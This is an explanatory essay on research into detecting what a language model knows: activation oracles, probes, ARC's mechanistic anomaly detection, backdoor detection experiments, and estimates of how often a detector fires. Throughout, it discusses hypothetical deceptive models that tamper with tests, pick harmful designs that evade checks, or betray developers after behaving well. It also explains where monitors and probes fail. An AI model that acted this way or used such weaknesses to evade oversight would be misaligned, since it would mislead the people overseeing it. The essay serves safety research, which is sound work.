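A probe answers a single question, which its builder has to know in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. In one example, a model had learned to hint at the word "tree" without writing it, and the oracle identified both the word and the game that the model was playing. A builder could give an oracle the activations from the end of M's refrigerant proposal and ask what M predicts will happen to the atmosphere.

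In a similar game, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had already recovered the secret word from a model's internals, partly by converting the activations of intermediate layers into word predictions (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). Questioning the model without examining its internals also worked. Like other secrets of this kind, a single word is probably much easier to find than a forecast about the ozone layer.

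An oracle can also reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that this is possible because activations contain a great deal of information about the text that produced them. If an oracle did this with the refrigerant proposal, it would be acting as an outside detector. It might report no harm because the proposal looks safe. Or it might work out the ozone damage from its own knowledge of chemistry, in which case its answer would be correct but would not show that M knew about the damage.

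To check whether the oracle reads M's forecast, the builder could give the oracle the proposal as ordinary text and ask the same question. If the answers are equally good, the activations have added nothing. A stricter check would give the same proposal to two versions of M, only one of which had learned atmospheric chemistry. An oracle that reads M's forecast should report ozone damage only for the version that had learned it.

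A more recent method starts from what a model is ready to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) measures how changes in a model's activations affect its later outputs, averaged over many contexts. The paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" at a given moment, as Bownds (2026) describes it in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*. These concepts lie in a band of intermediate layers, according to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026). The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest remains automatic.

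The lens could help a builder because it doesn't need labels for harm. If the concept of ozone appeared while M was writing a proposal that never mentioned it, the builder would have a reason to investigate. But the builder still wouldn't know what M predicts. "Ozone" and "damage" might appear because M expects the compound to cause damage, because M has just ruled that out, or because people often discuss refrigerants and ozone together. The lens also detects what M is ready to put into words, and M's knowledge of an unfamiliar harm might be in the processing that never reaches that stage.

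### How a human simulator gets a high score

M has to predict what people will write, so it probably represents both what chemists would think of a compound and what the compound would do. A probe could read either. Suppose the builder again compares chemists' judgments with laboratory results, this time to test two probes on 1,000 compounds that were not in the training set. The chemists wrongly approve ten harmful compounds and reject ten harmless ones, while M predicts every laboratory result correctly.

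| | Matches the chemists | Matches the laboratory | Correct on the 20 disputed compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe that reads M's forecast** | 980 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 20 of 20 |
| **Probe that reads what chemists would think** | 1,000 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | 0 of 20 |

If the builder scores the probes against the chemists' labels, the human simulator scores higher. The simulator is still 98 percent accurate against the laboratory's results, and a builder who had trained only that probe would probably be satisfied. Choosing the test compounds at random doesn't help the builder tell the two probes apart, because they agree on almost all compounds.

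The revealing test uses only the disputed compounds, just as Mallen and colleagues used only the questions on which Alice and Bob disagreed. The builder should train the probe on compounds where the chemists and the laboratory agree, leaving out close chemical relatives of the disputed ones. The disputed set needs both harmful compounds that the chemists judged safe and safe compounds that they judged harmful, because a probe that flagged everything would score perfectly if all the compounds were harmful. As in the tests of M's answers, M must also have predicted the laboratory's results correctly.

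Detecting a probe that reads only the topic requires a different test. The builder could write two nearly identical proposals for a compound that damages ozone, one of which releases the gas when the equipment is scrapped while the other collects and destroys it. M's forecasts of the consequences should be very different, so if the probe gives the proposals similar scores, it isn't reading the forecasts.

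The builder could also adapt the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues changed a model's judgement by adding a direction to its activations. The builder would add the probe's direction w to M's activations, then ask M to predict what instruments over Antarctica will record and what chemists will write in their reviews. If w represents M's forecast of ozone damage, the predicted measurements should change. If w represents the chemists' opinion, the predicted reviews should change and the predicted measurements should stay much the same. The builder could run this test without knowing whether the compound damages ozone. The result could still be hard to interpret, because M might treat the chemists' objections as evidence of real damage, and a large change to the activations could disrupt its predictions in other ways.

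Training M further can make a probe less reliable, so the builder would need to repeat these tests whenever M changed.

Like the tests of M's answers, testing a probe on the disputed compounds can expose a simulator only if it simulates people who know less than the testers. If a builder trained a probe on harms that chemists understood in 1970, such as fires and poisoning, and then tested it on CFC-11, a probe that imitated a 1970 chemist would fail because it would miss the ozone damage. But one that imitated a chemist of today would pass, because today's chemists know about CFCs, and it would still miss anything M has worked out that they haven't.

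## Judging an output by its causes and by the model's training

A builder can check a reporter or a probe only on cases where somebody knows the truth. ARC has proposed two ways to judge an output without first asking what M believes. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output that seems benign for an unfamiliar reason. The other approach records what M learns during training, so that whoever estimates the risk has the same information as M.

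### Two reasons a design can look safe

ARC's 2024 plan for strengthening an imperfect detector starts from the fact that a proposal can look benign either because it is benign or because M carefully chose it to look that way. An outside detector returns 0 in both cases, but M's computation should differ between them, because M has to do something different to produce each kind of proposal.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes how to look for it. For the engineering assistant, the builder would first collect a trusted set of refrigerant proposals that passed the ozone tests and were harmless. An automated search would then look for an explanation of why M's proposals pass so reliably. Perhaps M works out how each compound breaks down and discards any that would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, so the remaining compounds pass because they are safe. When a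 new proposal passes, the builder checks whether the same explanation covers it. The explanation would not cover a compound that M chose because the tests would miss its damage. It also would not cover one that M expected to pass only because the tests were too short to catch a slow reaction, so the method could also catch an M that is indifferent to the harm.

The explanation has to be mechanistic, meaning that it derives the result from M's weights and the inputs. The explanation "M proposes compounds that pass because its training rewarded passing" is true, but it applies equally to the honest and the deceptive proposal.

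In ARC's notation, f(x) is a number that measures some property of M's output, such as its score on the ozone tests, and E[f] is its average over the trusted set. For a new request x*, the builder asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that normally make the score vary. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. This method would flag only the requests that M handled in an unusual way, whether or not the requests themselves were strange.

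### Finding a glider

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) works through a case simple enough not to need a general definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have at the time. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors, A and B, sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later.

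Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors fired independently, B would fire 100 steps after A on only 0.0001 percent of steps, but in the example it does so on 0.01 percent. Scientists who have never heard of gliders train a model to reproduce these readings, and the model happens to work by filling a grid at random and simulating the rules.

A search for the cause of the extra coincidences might produce this short argument. The five cells of a glider appear in the right place with a probability of about 0.004 percent. Usually nothing blocks the glider's path, so it sets off both sensors. The resulting estimate is still too low, but it is 40 times the estimate that assumes the sensors are independent.

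To classify a new pair of readings, a program checks whether both conditions in the argument held, namely that the five cells appeared and the path was clear. If two separate gliders happened to hit the sensors 100 steps apart, the readings fail the check. Nobody has to understand what a glider is to run it. An explanation of M's refrigerants would be far longer, but the builder would use it the same way, checking whether each step that normally leads to a pass occurred this time.

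### Dropping the rare reasons

The trusted set may contain a few deceptive proposals that nobody noticed, and a full explanation of why its proposals passed would then include deception. In ARC's method, the builder picks a small number ε that is larger than the share of passes with bad causes. Any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the passes is "plausibly good". The builder flags a new proposal if even one plausibly good part fails to cover it.

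Suppose the full explanation contains four reasons for passing. The builder would not have these labels, only a long calculation with separable parts.

| Why the proposal passes | Share of trusted set | Flagged if ε is 0.1% | Flagged if ε is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The compound breaks down near the ground** | 70% | No | No |
| **It contains no chlorine or bromine** | 29.94% | No | No |
| **The coolant is a solid that cannot escape** | 0.05% | Yes | No |
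| **M chose it to get past the tests** | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |

With ε at 0.1 percent, the builder can leave out either of the last two reasons and still account for more than 99.9 percent of passes. The method therefore flags both the deceptive proposal and the harmless solid coolant. Reducing ε to 0.02 percent removes the false alarm, but the builder must then be confident that fewer than one in 5,000 trusted passes has a bad cause. In an extreme example from ARC, ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common innocent reasons, so the method cannot distinguish any one of them from tampering.

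The rule also needs a limit on how finely it can divide an explanation. Otherwise the builder could split "breaks down near the ground" into "breaks down near the ground and is for a bakery in Lyon" and "breaks down near the ground and is for anyone else". Leaving out the bakery part would hardly affect the total, so the bakery's refrigerant would trigger a flag, as would every other proposal with a rare feature. ARC hopes to prevent this by first finding one explanation and then allowing the removal only of parts it already contains, which would rule out the bakery split if the explanation has no part about bakeries.

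### Innocent solutions that are new

A more serious false alarm occurs when M solves a problem in a harmless way that is absent from the trusted set. In the vault, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the AI stops a thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, the method may flag a clever defence as well as tampering, since both are new.

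ARC considers this tolerable for some purposes. People could give the flagged cases extra scrutiny, or use M only for solutions that work in familiar ways. Those solutions might still be better than anything a person could design. But in a risk estimate, these flags would count as possible catastrophes. If M found a harmless new approach in one project in 10,000, the detector would fire at least 100 times per million outputs even if M were perfectly safe.

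ARC's proposed remedy uses two sensors. Suppose one ozone test exposes the coolant to ultraviolet light and another samples the air after a trial release. With any harmless coolant, old or new, both tests pass because nothing in it harms ozone. If M rigged the tests, each would pass because of separate tampering. The builder could therefore look for the latest cause that the two results share and ignore what led to that cause. In 2022 ARC thought this might work for simple explanations, but it was unsure and had mostly set the idea aside.

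David Matolcsi doubts that anyone can correctly separate the usual reasons for an output from the unusual ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. He finds it hard to believe that a method could classify this as the usual reason for a safe diamond and still classify tampering as unusual. He suspects that even an unfamiliar drill might cause a false alarm, while his former colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. He says they can hardly settle the disagreement without an algorithm to test.

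Matolcsi also describes a later ARC idea that relies on half-finished tampering leaving contradictions. If the builder removed half the actions from an honest AI's plan, the cameras might show an empty vault, but they would agree with each other. If the builder removed half of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera might show the diamond and another might not. Matolcsi thinks such experiments are promising but gives two cases where the idea may fail. An AI could hire people to do all the tampering, so that its plan contained no half-finished version of it. And if an honest AI was protecting the cameras from a thief, removing half of its work would leave some of them open to tampering, and the resulting contradictions would make the honest AI look dishonest.

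ARC often avoids the question of what counts as innocent by studying an easier case, in which M is trained to give the same answers as a slow, trusted AI system, but much faster. An anomaly is any answer that differs from the one the slow system would have given, and the aim is to detect anomalies without running the slow system. Matolcsi is pessimistic even here. If M is a strong chess program and the slow system examines every possible continuation, the two may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching M's activations to parts of that exhaustive search.

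Deceptive alignment raises the opposite worry, that the method would miss a real betrayal. A model that behaves well so that it can gain power later, and then betrays its developers to gain power, could be said to have the same reason throughout. ARC hopes that what makes the model's answers vary is different in the two cases. While the model is cooperating, its decision to be honest stays fixed and its answers change with its beliefs about the world. During a betrayal, they change with whatever serves its strategy. Either description could be right, and whether a detector would catch the betrayal depends on how it divides up the model's reasoning.

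### Tests with planted anomalies

Researchers have tested simpler kinds of anomaly detection on models known to have a second mechanism. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report EleutherAI's results on new quirky versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which they trained to switch to a faulty rule when the prompt contains certain names.

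The earlier models used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking whether Alice was missing. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names outside the trusted set. The trusted examples were easy questions with correct answers, and the detectors had to identify the faulty rule on hard questions.

One of the most successful detectors compared a model's activations with its activations on the trusted examples. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama. On Mistral it scored 0.926 even when the faulty rule gave the correct answer. That is encouraging for the builder, because the answers were the same and only how the model reached them differed.

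However, this detector had also used the unlabelled test questions, which included examples of the behaviour it was meant to detect. Detectors with access only to the trusted examples did somewhat worse, and a builder who has to catch a catastrophe the first time would also have only trusted examples. On Llama, every detector averaged below 0.8 outside arithmetic, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for all models and tasks. Tasks that were hard for one method were usually hard for the others, so combining several methods would probably not help much.

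These detectors measure how unusual the activations are but don't explain them. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani come closer to ARC's idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) by asking whether trusted examples can account for a new output. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the model's confidence in the new output and in its outputs on the trusted examples. If these confidences rise and fall together, the outputs probably depend on the same mechanism. If confidence in the new output follows a different pattern, the method flags that output.

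They tested this mainly on backdoors, where an attacker trains a model to behave differently when the input contains a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of a photograph. On image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was consistently above 0.98, even when an attacker had disguised the activations to evade detectors that read them.

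Keenan and colleagues attribute the success to the need for a backdoor to work without disturbing normal performance. A backdoor therefore tends to depend on changes to the weights that barely affect normal outputs, which separates it from the model's other behavior. A deceptive M might not have such a separate mechanism. ARC expects honest answers and betrayal to involve the same parts of a model, so a random change to the weights could affect both in similar ways.

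ARC had recommended backdoors as a test in 2022 because researchers know exactly which inputs are anomalous. It also suggested a more natural test, which uses stories where a character answers a question wrongly. The model may not know the answer, or it may think the character wouldn't know it. If a detector could tell these cases apart, that would be better evidence than success on backdoors that it would work in the refrigerant case, where the difference would also have arisen without being planted.

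### Recording what training teaches

Anomaly detection depends on finding an explanation inside a network that may have trillions of parameters. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, alongside M.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the idea with a logic puzzle. Suppose that M acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a formula of 100 clauses, and that a random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If someone wrote the formula at random, a reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. But if training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, that estimate could be far too low. An estimator that accounted for how training selected the formula would avoid this error. Training is computationally feasible and contains this information, so ARC hopes that a second process running alongside it could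 collect the information too. The second process would start by treating M as a random network and revise its estimate as training changed M.

If M learned a rule during training that links certain chemical bonds to ozone loss, the estimator would gain the rule at the same time and could count a compound with such a bond as catastrophic, even if no chemist knew the rule. Nobody would have to question M or find the right activations. But C would have to judge proposals by what this information implies, because a C that followed the chemists' opinion would still return 0.

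ARC intends the information for the "epistemically competitive" overseer and does not expect people to be able to read it. ARC's 2026 plan uses it in four stages. Developers would monitor training for new structure in the weights, then turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimate (one derived from a model's weights instead of from samples of its behaviour). They would combine the estimate with a description of the inputs to find the probability of catastrophe, then train M to lower that probability. Anomaly detection is an optional addition.

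### Why the finished weights may not be enough

It would be much easier to study the weights only after training had finished. The Alignment Research Center argues that this would fail in the worst case because of indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible. It would allow someone to scramble any program so that it still gave the right outputs but hid how it worked. More exactly, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no observer with realistic computing power could tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

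Suppose two versions of M make identical proposals in response to every request, but one predicts the ozone damage and the other never considers it. A knowledge-relative detector should be able to classify them differently. But if someone had scrambled the weights, no practical detector could tell the two versions apart, and asking for more proposals wouldn't help because those would be identical too.

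This does not show that ordinary training scrambles a network so thoroughly. Researchers have recovered some information from finished models with probes. The argument matters to ARC because ARC wants a method that works however M has organised its knowledge.

Monitoring training might avoid the problem because the monitor would detect each piece of structure as it entered the weights. Similarly, someone who watched a programmer write the original code would not need to unscramble the finished program. ARC believes that probes need this kind of monitoring to withstand an adversary, but it has not shown that monitoring is enough.

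ARC also suspects that watching a network form is closely related to finding a short description of a process that would produce it. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without data from human games, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would in principle be enough to recreate it. But using that description would mean repeating the whole training, so ARC imagines adding a series of longer descriptions that take less time to run.

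Matolcsi raised the practical objection that a company might apply ARC's method to a base model it had trained years earlier and was now only adapting. The monitor would then have missed the stage of training in which the model acquired most of its knowledge. He thought this could make ARC's plans unworkable unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

### What has to be explained

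Matolcsi's main objection to the programme is that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation in its weights. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because a man of that name became famous, and the weights do not contain the history that led to his election. ARC has to accept such facts without explanation. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" without explanation, it could fail to detect a deceptive model. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which facts to accept. He also worried that a search with limited resources would use them up explaining harmless details and never reach the deception.

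Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, replied that the plan had changed. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC expected to accept some facts about computations as given, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now intends to explain everything about a computation and accept as given only facts about the outside data. For a chess program with a known opponent, the estimator should predict how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out games would.

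Christiano argued that ARC only has to prefer simpler facts to draw the line. A model can store the link between "Barack" and "Obama" in very few parameters. The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks for simple facts about the data would not adopt it as one. The method would have to derive the good behaviour from simpler facts and the model's own reasoning, and that derivation should reveal whether the model is pretending.

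He also thought that the search would no longer need to divide a limited budget between important and unimportant details. ARC wants one explanation, roughly as large as the model, that captures the structure added in training. The estimator would work out unstructured details only when they were needed to answer a question, and could use more computation to get a better answer.

These replies give Matolcsi a more specific proposal to criticize, but they also require much more of the explanation. Christiano acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to record, and it has to separate learning about the data from testing the model's machinery. Christiano is fairly confident that ARC can do both, but ARC is not mainly working on this. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough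 to the work to respond in detail.

### ARC's progress and its odds

Anomaly detection is still only an idea. ARC's 2026 overview, whose author speaks only for himself, says that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or provided serious evidence for it. He adds that he can't begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic, but ARC has mostly put anomaly detection aside while it tries to understand why models perform well. *MAD Agenda*, a post by a researcher outside ARC, aims only to propose conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

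The work on recording structure during training is also at an early stage. The overview calls many of the ideas half-baked and says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example. It adds that good toy examples would be a huge success and that continued failure would be a serious warning.

In 2026, Christiano estimated about a 10 percent chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems made its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to make estimates that sampling could not provide.

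He divides the programme into two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a neural network is not much harder than training the network. Matolcsi recalls that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 percent chance, while he puts it at roughly zero.

Christiano still thinks the work is worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

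## Estimating how often such a detector would fire

ARC's plan to explain a whole network may take years and may fail. A builder who wants an estimate sooner has to choose one of the imperfect readouts and fix its details. For a probe, these are its weights, the layer and tokens it reads, and the threshold t. For a readout that questions M, they are the questions and the copy of M that answers them. The builder can then calculate a probability without first settling what M knows.

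### One larger function

ARC treats the detector C as a neural network too, so M and C together form one larger network that takes a request and outputs 1 or 0. A frozen readout fits the same scheme, except that it also receives M's internal activity. If a(x) stands for M's activations while it handles the request x, and R for the frozen readout, the larger function is

F(x) = R(x, M(x), a(x)),

and the builder wants P(F(x) = 1), with x still drawn from D.

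Every part of F is a fixed calculation, so this probability is as well defined as the chance that a fixed version of GPT-4 finds bugs in M's code. The builder can also include the source of the requests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests putting a generative model in front to turn random bits into realistic inputs, so that the whole calculation runs from random bits to a verdict.

However, P(F(x) = 1) is the probability that the readout fires, and the formula does not include M's knowledge. If R is a human simulator, an exact calculation gives the probability that M proposes something chemists would object to. If R has learned to detect chlorine, it gives the probability that M proposes a compound containing chlorine. A better estimation method would make either number more accurate, but would not make it a better measure of what M knows.

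### A signal of one in a trillion

The estimate depends heavily on the readout, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose a deceptive M knowingly causes large-scale harm on one request in a billion, or 10^-9, and the readout fires on one in 1,000 of those requests. Real catastrophes then contribute 10^-9 × 10^-3 = 10^-12 to the estimate, or one firing per trillion requests. False alarms make up the rest. A benign M that never knowingly causes harm would produce only false alarms, and the table uses the same false-alarm rate for both models.

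| Readout | Firings per trillion requests, benign M | Firings per trillion requests, deceptive M |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms at 10^-11, catches 1 in 1,000** | 10 | 11 |
| **False alarms at 10^-14, catches 1 in 1,000** | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| **False alarms at 10^-14, fails in exactly the harmful cases** | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10^-11, the deceptive M sets off the readout only 10 percent more often than the benign one. To tell them apart, the builder would need to estimate how often the readout fires to within about 5 percent. The builder would also need to know the false-alarm rate that precisely, because in practice there is no benign version of M to compare with.

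With false alarms at 10^-14, the deceptive M sets off the readout about 100 times as often as the other model. An estimate off by a factor of five in either direction would still separate the two, so ARC's hope for rough estimates makes sense in this case. But if the readout fails in exactly the harmful cases, it fires equally often for both models, and even a perfect estimate can't tell them apart. That could happen with a kind of harm missing from the readout's training examples.

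The estimate would also be a poor forecast. Over a billion requests, the deceptive M would cause about one catastrophe on average, while an estimate of 1.01 × 10^-12 implies about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the readout fires even once. The builder can't correct this by multiplying by 1,000, because measuring how many catastrophes the readout catches would require examples of M knowingly causing harm that nobody else had recognised.

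Researchers have not demonstrated a false-alarm rate anywhere near as low as 10^-14. Google DeepMind's probe for cyberattack requests flagged 0.7 percent of short, ordinary prompts, which is 700 billion times that rate.

### One chance in a million

ARC has suggested that a detector may need only a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe. One way to see why is to let c be the lowest chance that the readout fires on any kind of catastrophe. Then

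P(catastrophe) ≤ P(F(x) = 1) / c.

If c is one in a million and developers train M until the probability of firing is 10^-18, the probability of catastrophe is at most 10^-12.

The bound fails if c is only an average. Suppose 1 percent of the deceptive M's catastrophes involve refrigerants, and the readout catches a tenth of those and nothing else. It catches one catastrophe in 1,000 overall, as in the example above. If developers trained M to lower the estimate, they could bring it to zero by removing only the refrigerant catastrophes, leaving the other 99 percent.

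A low catch rate also requires a lower false-alarm rate. If c is one in a million and M causes harm on one request in a billion, real detections add only 10^-15 to the estimate. A false-alarm rate of 10^-14 would then produce ten false alarms for every real detection.

A frozen readout gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same output and activations, so the chance that it fires has to come from differences between requests. Thousands of differently worded requests might lead M to propose the same harmful compound, and the readout might fire on a few of them. The builder could also add randomness, for example by drawing a follow-up question from a very large set, so that M could not predict which question to prepare for.

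ARC would add an anomaly detector, A, for catastrophes that C cannot recognise. A fires if C has returned 0 for an unusual reason. Developers would train M to lower the probability that either C or A fires, so the function to estimate would also include A. With a frozen readout, A might catch an M whose forecast had moved to activations that the probe doesn't read.

### Checks that share a cause

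The builder could try to reduce false alarms by making the readout harder to trigger. Wu and Hilton note that avoiding false positives would take a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident. For example, the builder might require three probes to fire together. If each probe gave a false alarm on one request in 100,000, independently of the others, all three would give a false alarm together on one request in 10^15.

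Independence also greatly reduces the number of samples the estimate needs. ARC gives the example of a C that returns 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. C then returns 1 with probability 10^-18. An estimator that uses this structure needs about three million samples to find that probability, while plain sampling would need about 10^18.

Three probes that read the same activations probably don't make independent mistakes, so multiplying their probabilities would probably give the wrong answer. In an example from ARC, a circuit outputs 1 if the bits x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and the bits x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each pair meets its condition a quarter of the time, so multiplying gives 1/16. But both pairs include x₂, so the circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time.

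In a neural network, the overlap can be much harder to notice. One simple way to estimate P(F(x) = 1) without running samples is to work through the network layer by layer. The estimator starts with a description of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and uses it to work out a similar description of the first layer's activations. It repeats this step for each layer until it reaches the probability that the last layer outputs 1. ARC uses this method to explain the problem but considers it fundamentally flawed, partly because each new description leaves out how the network computed the earlier values.

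ARC demonstrates the flaw with a two-layer network. The first layer computes a pseudorandom bit, h(x), which is 1 for half of all inputs and follows no pattern the estimator can detect. It passes both x and the bit to the second layer, which computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two bits match. They always match, so the network outputs 1 with probability 1. But the estimator can't detect how the first bit depends on x, so it treats the two bits as independent coin tosses and estimates the probability as 0.5.

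The error grows quickly with the number of checks. Suppose a readout fires only if 20 checks are all positive, and each check is positive exactly when the same pseudorandom bit is 1. The readout then fires on half of all requests. An estimator that treats the checks as 20 independent coin tosses gives 2^-20, or about one in a million, which is too low by a factor of more than 500,000.

Rare features make this worse. ARC imagines a C that flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature of M controls each direction, and each feature is independently active 1 percent of the time, the probability that C flags an action is (1/100)^20 = 10^-40. But if a single feature controls all 20 directions, the probability is 1/100.

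A readout of M's knowledge creates such links by design, because it examines the calculations M used to choose its output. The link is especially close when the readout works by putting questions to a frozen copy of M. M works out the chemistry to write the proposal, and the copy may work it out again to answer. The estimator then has to handle a much larger version of ARC's two-layer network.

Missing a link can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a benign M considers many compounds, predicts ozone damage for one in 100, and discards those before it writes its proposal. The readout would almost never fire on a finished proposal, but an estimator that missed the link between M's forecast and M's choice would give a rate of one harmful proposal in 100.

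If M is deceptive, the more serious danger is an estimate that is too low. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagines three neurons that each check a detail such as the president's name, and a model that misbehaves if all three fire. If testers randomise the details separately and each neuron fires on one input in 1,000, multiplying the three probabilities gives the correct answer, 10^-9. But testers might draw the details from complete, consistent scenarios of the future. If one scenario in 10,000 convinces the model that it is 2032, all three neurons fire on it, and the true probability is at least 100,000 times higher than 10^-9.

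To correct the error, the estimator has to find the shared cause, calculate the probability separately for each value of that cause, and average the results. With the 20 checks, the probability is 1 if the bit is 1 and 0 if it isn't, so the average is 1/2. ARC applies the same idea to logical formulas. Suppose 20 clauses each hold with probability 7/8, and one variable makes all of them hold whenever it is true. Multiplying gives (7/8)^20, or about 7 percent, but the variable is true half the time, so the probability that all 20 hold is at least 50 percent. The main difficulty in a large network is finding which of the many possible connections matter.

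### Activations that no sample has shown

Even a good description of M's usual activations may not be enough, because the builder trained and tested the readout on outputs whose consequences people know, while the estimate concerns activations that no sample has produced. A linear probe gives a score to any list of numbers. If one activation grows to ten times its usual size, its contribution to the score grows tenfold, whatever that activation means inside M. The result could reflect a forecast of harm or only a strange combination of features, and nobody has an example to check it against.

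The estimator could also leave out the feature that the readout needs. ARC considers describing a layer by a set of features chosen because they fit its activations well on average. A "lethality" feature might be very informative about the risk of catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical behaviour. Without that feature, the estimated probability that the readout fires might be zero. ARC regards finding a measure of fit that gives enough weight to such features as a major open question.

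ARC also identifies a dilemma about which activations the description should allow. Suppose M computes the year in two places and a later layer checks that the two results agree, as they do on every real input. If the description allows them to disagree, the estimator assigns some probability to failures that never happen, and the readout could give any output on those impossible activations.

If the estimator instead allowed only activations that some input really produces, it would bring back the search that the method was meant to avoid. Its estimate would be exact for some distribution of inputs, so it could be above zero only if that distribution included a catastrophic input. ARC's example is a function with N possible inputs that is equally likely to return 0 for all of them or to return 1 for one of them and 0 for the rest. If nobody can tell which, a reasonable estimate of the probability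 of a 1 on a random input is 1/(2N). An estimator restricted to real activations would have to estimate 0 unless it found the input that returns 1. ARC suggests keeping only summary properties, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any actual distribution could have all of them.

### Readouts that reason or use tools

A linear probe at least keeps F short, which is an advantage over an outside detector that has to investigate the proposal for itself.

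A readout that reasons before reaching a verdict is a much longer computation. ARC imagines building C from a group of GPT-5 models that carefully investigate M's output, and accepts that C might take much longer to run than M. If a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the estimator has to account for a million layer calculations, with each new token depending on the earlier ones. Token choice is also abrupt, so a tiny change in the activations can replace one word with another and change all the reasoning that follows.

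ARC hopes that the errors won't build up in this way. A model's reasoning has to stay reliable over a long chain, so something must stop small disturbances from spreading, and an estimator might use it too. ARC therefore expects most of the difficulty to come from a single pass through the network. This seems plausible when many lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion, but less so when the verdict depends on one observation, such as noticing that a refrigerant is stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere.

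Tools create another difficulty. A Python program is a fixed calculation, so it can be part of F, but the result of a laboratory test depends on the world as well as on x. ARC has considered replacing a tool's result with the model's expectations about it. That would make F a mathematical function again, but the estimate would depend on more of what the model believes.

### Tests on small language models

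Experiments have so far used much simpler events. Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two and four layers, and the event was a chosen token being the model's most likely next token. They used eight kinds of input, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. For each kind, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. The measured values are uncertain for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

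Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues also apply to responses from an unsafe model. Suppose a model outputs a token only when three particular words appear in its input, and each appears independently with a probability of one in 1,000. The true probability of the output is 10^-9. A tester could raise each word's probability to one half, so that all three appear in about one run in eight. Each success is then weighted by 8 × 10^-9, the ratio of its original probability to its raised one, and the average over all runs comes to about 10^-9. One method adjusted each word's probability separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could also find words that produced the output only in combination.

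The other two methods used activations. Quadratic logit decomposition split each final activation into a part along a direction that favours the chosen token and a remainder. It then combined every such part with every remainder, turning 65,000 real activations into more than four billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the token. The simplest method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score.

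Importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Fitting a bell curve was hardly better than guessing the same number every time. Fitting one to a linear probe's scores to estimate how often the probe fires may therefore work poorly too, because the calculation would be almost the same.

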